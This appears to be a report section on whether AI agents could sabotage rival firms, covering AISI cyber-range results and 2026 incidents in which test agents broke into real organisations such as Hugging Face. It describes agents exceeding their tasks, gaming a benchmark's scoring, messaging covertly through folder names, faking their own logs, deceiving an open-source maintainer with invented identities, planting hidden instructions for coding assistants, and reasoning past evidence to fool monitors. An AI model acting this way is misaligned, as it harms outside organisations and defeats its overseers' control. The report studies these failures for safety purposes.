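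Only a few small experiments come close to having agents run a business, but an agent doesn't need to run a whole firm to sabotage a rival. Marlow's agent could set Penrose's stock records to zero with only a sales target, an internet connection and permission to work unattended for a weekend. Many firms could grant that much authority without thinking of the agent as a manager, and the survey can't show how many already have.

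### Attacks on practice networks

Testers use a cyber range to measure how well an agent can break into a network. The range is a simulated computer network that an attacker can wreck without harming a real organisation. Testers also use puzzles that each check one skill, but the range is more demanding. A real attack usually requires chaining dozens of steps across many machines.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

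AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good versions could differ by at least as much as these two did about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before. Cooling Tower focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment.

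A 30% success rate is too low for managing a shop but may be enough for sabotage. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. Someone at a defended company may well notice the failures, but The Last Ones had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

AISI also estimates time horizons for narrower cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are becoming too easy to settle the question. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview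 solved all six every time.

### A harder network

AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a range with proper defences and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted way in. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it is the closest of these tests to corporate sabotage. AISI spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, helped review the design.

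On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which AISI's chief executive admitted that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

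The models received only an objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses about its defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A company's agent with a loosely worded goal would need the same skill because it would have no plan of attack to follow.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). In the hotel contract example, Marlow's agent could disrupt Penrose's website for £100,000, which now looks high by comparison. The $168 excludes many costs, including those of obtaining an unrestricted model and hiding afterwards. But if an attack costs almost nothing to carry out, deterrence depends almost entirely on the chance of punishment and the agent's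 own reluctance.

### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was small and entirely on the fictional company's premises, while most real firms rely on cloud services.

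A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, though they still had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI acknowledges the models in effect began as intruders who were already partly inside the network. The next version will separately test a start from outside the network.

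The range also lacked staff to deceive and forgotten old systems, which made it harder to break into than a real company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help.

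AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, which larger budgets or better supporting software could improve. It would be too strong as a claim about attacks on real companies, because a good security team might stop a model more skilled than either Astra model.

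For covert sabotage, the missing security team is probably the most important gap. Penrose may not need to keep Marlow's agent out if it can prove afterwards who broke in, and a range that records only whether the agent succeeded doesn't show how likely such proof is.

In a separate test, Irregular set GPT-6 Astra against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over an earlier model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. A firm whose most important systems are as hard to attack as the Elite targets may still be fairly safe from this generation of models.

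### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities on a scale that includes High and, above it, Critical. It defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical after the model, among other things, took control of a computer through the computer's web browser. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when it launched in November.

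When a company calls its own model dangerous, it is also advertising it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, some of whom pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. The Astra models' Critical rating now has outside support, as AISI said its Zero Energy results were consistent with that rating.

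### Attacks that nobody requested

On Zero Energy, AISI told the models to break in, but in a test it published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other organisations rely on, in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The test was entirely simulated, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's classifiers, which screen for dangerous cyber activity.

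OpenAI's own simulation seems to support the opposite conclusion. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found 34 serious violations by Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 by Sol. In one violation, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

Both results could be right, because the tests covered different situations. AISI also counted completed attacks, so a model that is better at hacking would score higher even if it were no more willing to attack. OpenAI's figure for Astra comes to about one serious violation in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a retailer whose agents did 10,000 similar tasks a month could expect about six.

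### Who can use these abilities

OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers in September, so ordinary customers can't rent the model that AISI tested. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and it would probably refuse if Marlow's managers asked it outright to break into Penrose's network.

Refusals help less when the agent comes up with the idea itself, because there is no request to refuse. Marlow would then depend on the model's training and the provider's monitoring. OpenAI says its safeguards have to cover two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised action by the model.

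A manager could also avoid the provider by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so open models will match it between January and April 2027 if the gap stays at four to seven months. The NCSC also expects this to happen during 2027.

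No provider could then cut Marlow off or hand its logs to a court. The remaining safeguards would be Marlow's own supervision, the law and Penrose's defences.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Penrose can use the same models as Marlow, and it has some advantages. It can examine its own systems without breaking in first, and once it repairs a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw again. When the maker of a shared program repairs it, every customer who installs the update benefits. AI developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it launched Mythos Preview alongside an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

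A defender may benefit from using the same model as the attacker. Suppose Penrose's systems have 20 flaws, and each side's model has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the two sides' misses are independent, there is a 62% chance that Marlow finds at least one flaw that Penrose missed. If both use the same model and it always misses the same flaws, Marlow finds nothing that Penrose hasn't found. The real chance is probably between zero and 62%, since a model can find different flaws on different runs and an attacker can pay for more runs.

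The example assumes that Penrose repairs everything it finds, but defenders tend to fall behind on repairs. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technology officer at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Marlow loses little if its agent accidentally crashes Penrose's checkout during a break-in, whereas Penrose loses sales if its own agent crashes the checkout with a careless repair.

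Events in 2026 give each side of this argument some support. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC then reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks from September onwards. The attackers were using old weaknesses, and their tools could do nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

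The NCSC's annual report describes a similar pattern for the year to August. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Most victims would have gained more from fixing known problems than from finding new ones.

The balance therefore seems to depend more on how quickly a company makes repairs than on whose model is better. The NCSC now advises firms to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days. A firm that takes two weeks gives an attacker time for about 20 consecutive runs of the length GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy. Large companies with good security teams may move fast enough, but many small ones won't, and a model can't help a shop that never changes the default password on its inventory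 software.

Better defence could even make an attack more tempting for a while. If Marlow's agent knows of a flaw that Penrose will probably find in its next security check, the agent has a reason to exploit it before then. Marlow's expected loss of this advantage is a small version of the shift in power that Fearon describes.

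## Incidents in which AI agents entered outside organisations

The practice networks in these tests belonged to fictional companies, but during 2026 agents from several AI developers also got into the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Because the networks and their defences were real, these incidents are better evidence than any cyber range of what agents can do and of failures to control them, but they reveal little about commercial motive, since nearly all the agents were trying to pass a test.

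### The attack on Hugging Face

The biggest incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve secret data, called the flag. In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these tasks. The agents that later did most of the damage ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended to keep all of them off the internet and out of contact with one another.

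Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that one agent noticed it could leave messages for the others in the folder names of a shared software store. Over five days, about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

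The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, so they expected a scoring model to check how they had obtained the flag, and they spent days trying to fool that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

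That effort led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of similar tests that would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts that someone had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part. OpenAI reports that they went from having access to a single machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories.

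At first, OpenAI said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring. They used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining in the busiest hour. Information about the scoring came up in 97 cases, and solutions or records of earlier attempts came up in 89, so the two accounts differ less than they seem. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

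None of the seven kinds of reason in the classification concerned OpenAI's business. Hugging Face competes with OpenAI to some degree, because it distributes free models that firms can use instead of OpenAI's, but OpenAI is also its customer. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent had enough access to do serious damage, and a saboteur with the same access would have behaved very differently.

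### Uneven restraint

The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and one noted that its user had authorised an attack on the test's target server but not on Hugging Face. Few stopped as a result. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it could have, but kept exploring with access it had no right to. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system) and asked the other agents for permission, but they didn't go ahead with the plan.

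Oddly, an agent hesitated over a polite email in the middle of a break-in. Fable 5 was similarly selective in the vending-machine simulations, where it formed cartels but refused to commit insurance fraud. A company that relies on training to stop its agent from harming competitors could find that the training prevents some kinds of harm and not others.

The other agents' behaviour seems to have mattered more. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some ruined their own chances at their tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. The agents mostly cooperated, and no agent's success came at another's expense, unlike in Anthropic's turf war, where copies of one model fought because each was obstructing the others.

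If a firm ran 1,200 agents and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into a competitor's systems and sharing it with the others, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did so. The firm's safety would then depend on whether the other agents followed. Most agents followed in July, but OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents. A model without that training might be less likely to join.

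The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, and the ones that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they hoped to fool the scoring software, not people. But the logs that might prove Marlow's agent broke into Penrose's site are similar records, so an agent that can fake entries could lower the chance of detection and weaken deterrence.

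### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had plenty of notice. On 8 May, an agent in a training run was filling in a spreadsheet that referred to online files it couldn't open, so it tried to break through to the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note in the shared software store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and began to answer them. By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI had seen some of this.

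An automatic alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the software store, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI erased the messages and repaired the flaw that had given the agents control, then resumed testing on 7 July. A new message board appeared the next day.

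Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time. Monitoring software raised an alert in June, but the people who saw it misjudged it. Marlow's managers could make the same mistake if an alert showed that their agent had tried an odd password and they took it for a glitch.

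OpenAI was also slow to connect the attack with its own agents. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI system had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered its agents' likely role on 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its own systems. By then a week had passed since Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests at once, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model.

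### Break-ins that the victims never noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases from this search, and in August Anthropic found a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, the security company behind the MegaCorp experiment. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In each exercise, Claude worked alone, looking for a flag.

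In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it identified the company as real and continued the attack. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records, which makes this the case with the most direct damage to a victim.

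Without choosing a victim, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email account to do this, and it looked for money to buy a phone number with which to register the account. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used the login details it collected there to get into the company's database.

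An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the company as real and stopped. Anthropic first took this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript. In the fourth case, in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

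An error in an exercise by the contractor Irregular also led a model from a second, competing developer, OpenAI, into an outside system. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), a fictional target's name again matched a real web address, and the model exploited the real site.

Models from Meta and Google have also entered other companies' systems during tests, so the problem goes beyond the two developers that have published the most detail. An OpenAI agent also opened files on an Australian government portal. This was presumably the breach that OpenAI was reportedly slow to disclose to Australia.

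### Runs with the internet left open on purpose

AISI, which tests AI models for the British government, had an incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, spread across seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

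In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

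During the same activity, Mythos 5 tried to attack other AI agents by planting hidden instructions where it expected automated coding assistants to read and obey them. It also left accounts and directions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs therefore weren't independent, so the share that went wrong is a poor guide to how often a new agent would start such an attack by itself.

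An alert about data leaving through an anonymity network revealed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert.

| Incident | What the agent wanted | Victim | What failed | Who noticed, and when | Victim's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July | Information about a test's scoring | Hugging Face, a partial competitor | Containment, and people's response to alerts | Hugging Face, within about two days | Used AI to detect and analyse the attack |
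| Anthropic's first three cases, from April | A flag | Three organisations, with no known rivalry | Contractor's set-up, instructions, monitoring | Anthropic, up to three months later | None, as the victims hadn't noticed |
| Anthropic's fourth case, January | A flag | Outside organisations, with no known rivalry | Contractor's set-up, monitoring | Anthropic, about seven months later | None known |
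| OpenAI model in Irregular's exercise | A flag | A real website, with no known rivalry | Contractor's set-up | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | None known |
| AISI's runs, July | The solution to a practice network | An open-source project and its maintainer | Instructions and monitoring | AISI, after three days | A person refused the code |

Hugging Face was the only organisation here that detected a successful break-in by itself. In Anthropic's first three cases, the agents got into most of the victims' systems using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and none of the victims had noticed. If these victims are typical, a competitor's agent could have been inside many companies undetected. Sabotage is harder to overlook than data copying, though, because something eventually stops working, even if the victim blames a bug.

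### Whether bad test set-ups explain the incidents

The developers' first explanation was that people had configured the tests badly. Anthropic wrote in July that its cases were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Claude had orders to attack a target and a prompt telling it that everything it could reach was simulated, so it had some reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation. Such exercises normally include realistic details, so a convincing website alone wouldn't prove that the target was real. Irregular added, in a statement in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, that rigorous testing is meant to find such problems.

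Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, told PBS that anyone who gives an AI a goal and lets it choose the method shouldn't be surprised when it goes beyond the intended scope. On this view, a better-sealed test would have hidden the behaviour without removing it.

Anthropic has since moved much closer to this view. It re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It calls this "biased reasoning" and counts Fable 5's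 excuses for price-fixing as a milder example.

That is a worrying trait in a company's agent. Marlow's agent could similarly conclude that Penrose's stock program was a shared industry database, or that a default password was an invitation. Its reasoning could also mislead its supervisor. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

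Misconfiguration explains even less of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws to get out, and many of them wrote that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. In its own runs, AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, although it had not told them what they mustn't do there. AISI is still unsure how far Mythos 5 believed that the people it was deceiving were fictional.

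The developers have a better defence in the safeguards they had switched off for the tests. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. A retailer that rents a model normally gets such filters, so Marlow's agent is probably less dangerous than these incidents suggest. The incidents are more relevant to AI developers, which compete with one another and routinely run their most capable models without the filters.

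Newer models also seem more careful. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated copy of its incident, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They could therefore act harmfully less often in a real company's systems, but Anthropic is reluctant to draw firm conclusions from a simulation.

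Hugging Face reported its break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and AISI, which sells no models, published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes. Both organisations would have had to cooperate for the disclosures to be a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. Some commentators suspected such a stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and developers do benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

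A more reasonable complaint is that the developers have had too much say over what outsiders could examine. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered and could remove non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on its seven questions. Six closely matched ones that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators spent six days on the premises and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their remit did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training.

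METR has called for investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR broader access, for an initial eight weeks, to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Until the causes are known, nobody can be confident that a developer has fixed more than the situations it now tests for. Anthropic's search found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

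### How the victims answered

Hugging Face came closest to an automated response. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorting security alerts helped to flag the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It used the findings to fix the vulnerabilities and change its passwords, and it reported the crime to the police. The disclosure mentions no attempt to attack the intruder's systems.

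The leading commercial models' filters blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with the analysis because the material contained real attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. The same filters would presumably block a victim that tried to retaliate with a commercial model, which makes automated retaliation less likely. But Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. If many companies follow that advice for defensive reasons, more of them will have a model they could use to counter-attack without a provider being able to stop them.

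An automatic counter-attack on the apparent source would also have risked damaging another victim. OpenAI's agents launched much of the attack from a program they had taken over, which was run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face instead asked Modal to cut off the agents' access.

Hugging Face learned who was responsible four days after its announcement, when it compared findings with OpenAI and saw that both had discovered the same stolen login details. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so a very thorough agent might have identified the source sooner. But the name would have shown only that the attack had passed through OpenAI's systems, not that OpenAI's staff knew nothing about it. An agent that assumed they had ordered the attack would have retaliated against a company that wanted to help.

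In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, the head of the security company Bugcrowd, predicts that attacks on AI agents will become the main way to break into companies. Axios notes that most known cases so far involve agents acting in unintended ways, not agents hacking one another. The instructions that Mythos 5 planted for coding assistants are an exception, but those assistants had done nothing to Mythos 5, and there is no sign that any fought back.

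### From passing a test to harming a competitor

In at least one large campaign, the motive came from people. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies whom it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude agents against about 30 organisations. The spies chose the targets, and the agents did most of the work. The spies got round the model's training by pretending to do legitimate security testing. This case matches the ordered break-in in the Marlow example. Managers at a company could copy the method, and one of the few obstacles would be the provider's monitoring, which is how Anthropic caught the spies.

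The 2026 incidents belong to the second route, where the agent chooses to break in because that serves its assigned goal. No incident known by early December 2026 fits the third route, where an agent pursues goals of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in its four cases, and even the large group at OpenAI was working on test scores.

How often this would happen in ordinary business is unknown. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a gap this wide suggests that the rate depends heavily on the details of the task and the agent's access.

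In most of the incidents, the agents went outside after the intended route had failed or seemed to have failed. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, and misconfigured prompts led some of AISI's agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. A manager who gives an agent an unreachable sales target may put it in a similar position. Blocked routes don't fully explain the behaviour, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

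Unlike a shop's agent, these agents had instructions to hack something, so Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI's records from May are a small piece of evidence against that, at least for OpenAI's models. An agent that needed a missing protein database for a routine task guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and searched there using someone else's login, which it had found exposed on the internet. The harm was slight, but nobody had asked that agent to attack anything, so the case is closer to Marlow's than the attack in July is.

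## Past sabotage between companies and the law that restrains it

People at rival companies have set out to hurt competitors, sometimes with software that carried out the damage automatically, though none of the agents in the 2026 break-ins had that aim. Nobody knows how often companies sabotage each other, because the record contains only cases in which a victim noticed the harm, suspected a competitor and complained publicly. The known disputes are therefore a better guide to how companies behave once they are fighting, and what makes them stop, than to how common sabotage is.

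### Adware that deleted its competitors

In 2004, DirectRevenue and Avenue Media made adware, software that shows pop-up advertisements. Few people wanted it, and it often arrived with free downloads or through security holes. A BusinessWeek investigation, reprinted by Toner News as *The Plot To Hijack Your Computer*, found that an adware company could earn up to a penny a day from each computer. But one adware program often installed others, and a computer with half a dozen could become so slow that its owner removed them all.

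DirectRevenue dealt with the other companies' programs by deleting them. The internet consultant Edelman recorded an example in *Direct Revenue Deletes Competitors from Users’ Disks*. On 17 November 2004, DirectRevenue's software on his test computer contacted the company's server and received a list of instructions. It then shut down Avenue Media's program, Internet Optimizer, removed the settings that made it start with Windows, and deleted its files, without anyone at DirectRevenue having to make a decision about that particular computer.

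Avenue Media noticed that its traffic had fallen from two million hits a day to one million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Adware firm sues rival for software sabotage*. Its program had been earning $20,000 to $25,000 a day, so if earnings fell in line with traffic, it was losing at least $10,000 a day. The company traced the cause to DirectRevenue and sued. Attribution was unusually easy because the instructions came from DirectRevenue's own server and listed Avenue Media's files by name.

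Konrad showed that in a crowded market, damaging one competitor mostly helps the others. DirectRevenue avoided this problem by attacking many competitors. Court documents summarised by Edelman, in *People of the State of New York v. Direct Revenue, LLC*, name at least seven companies or products whose software it removed. Once the deletion system existed, DirectRevenue could target another program by adding only a few lines of instructions.

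Other adware makers built similar weapons and used them against DirectRevenue. In February 2004, its chief executive, Joshua Abram, advised his staff by email to think twice about going on the offensive while potential investors were examining the company. But he said they shouldn't wait to counter if someone was "slaughtering us" in the meantime.

In court, DirectRevenue argued that users had agreed to a licence that let it disable other adware. Edelman's test weakened that argument, because his computer had acquired the software through a security hole and he never saw a licence. In its *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, DirectRevenue also disclosed that Avenue Media had earned more than $800,000 by distributing the DirectRevenue software that was deleting Avenue Media's own program.

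No court ruled on the argument. By February 2005, the two companies had reportedly settled. Neither paid the other, and each agreed to stop disabling the other's software. Either company can easily check such a truce by installing both programs on a spare computer and seeing whether one disables the other. A promise not to enter each other's systems secretly is harder to check.

DirectRevenue, whose sales reached $39 million in 2004, paid Avenue Media nothing. It later agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, but that case concerned harm to consumers, not competitors. The legal deterrent to sabotaging Avenue Media therefore amounted to little more than a lawyer's fees.

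### Tencent against Qihoo

A much larger fight broke out in China in 2010. Tencent owned QQ, a popular messaging program, and Qihoo made an antivirus program called 360. Yicai Global's *Qihoo Founder Gives First-Hand Account of 2010 Dispute With Tencent* traces the quarrel to Tencent's decision to push its antivirus program, QQ Doctor, on all QQ users. Qihoo's president thought QQ Doctor was a copy of 360. Both companies gave away their software and made money from advertising and extra services, so each lost income when its program was removed from a computer.

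In September, Tencent encouraged QQ users to install an upgraded version of its security software. Qihoo accused Tencent of scanning users' private data, then released a program that it said would protect them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute between Qihoo 360 and Tencent*. The program, KouKou Bodyguard, examined QQ, displayed alarming results, such as a health score of 4 and faults in 31 of 40 items, and offered a green button to repair the faults. Pressing the button replaced part of QQ's security interface with Qihoo's, according to the court summary in WIPO's *Qihoo and QGOA v. Tencent Technology and Tencent Computer*. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, said the program also removed Tencent's advertisements and stopped QQ from upgrading, according to Marbridge Daily's *Tencent CEO* (2010).

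On 3 November, Tencent told users to remove all of Qihoo's software or lose access to QQ. Qihoo launched a web version of QQ so that users could keep both, and Tencent immediately blocked it. Qihoo then withdrew KouKou Bodyguard and called for a three-day boycott of QQ. Global Voices (2010) places all of this on the same day, two days after the companies took their dispute to court. People can evidently escalate quickly without AI agents.

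That evening, Tencent set terms that required Qihoo to remove two of its programs from users' computers, publicly pledge to stop interfering, apologise and pay compensation, according to Marbridge Daily (2010). The dispute ended only after the government stepped in. Qihoo announced the next day that state departments had intervened, according to a second WIPO case summary. On 21 November, the industry ministry ordered both companies to apologise within five working days, stop attacking each other and make their products compatible, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China’s MIIT Solicits Comments on Draft Internet Rules*. Both apologised. By then, Tencent had said that the dispute was affecting at least five million people, as quoted in The Next Web's *Chinese Government ‘harmonises’ tech. firms’ feud* (2010).

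The ministry could stop the fighting without deciding who was more to blame, but the courts had to decide that, and they took far longer. Tencent sued Qihoo over KouKou Bodyguard in June 2011 and won 5 million yuan, then about $800,000, and a public apology. China's Supreme People's Court upheld the award in February 2014, more than three years after the events. Qihoo had argued that its program showed the internet's innovative spirit. The court replied that excusing interference with other companies' products as technical progress would lead to a "law of the jungle".

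### False taxi bookings

A saboteur doesn't need to tamper with the victim's software. In March 2016, Uber sued its Indian competitor Ola in the Delhi High Court. According to Reuters' *Uber v Ola* (2016), Uber claimed that Ola had created about 94,000 fake Uber accounts, used them to make more than 405,000 bookings and then cancelled the rides. A lawyer for Uber told AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that the company compensated its drivers for cancelled rides. Reuters' *Uber vs Ola* also reports that on New Year's Eve, callers told drivers in New Delhi to switch off the app, saying it had a technical fault, and that the drivers later learned Uber had made no such calls.

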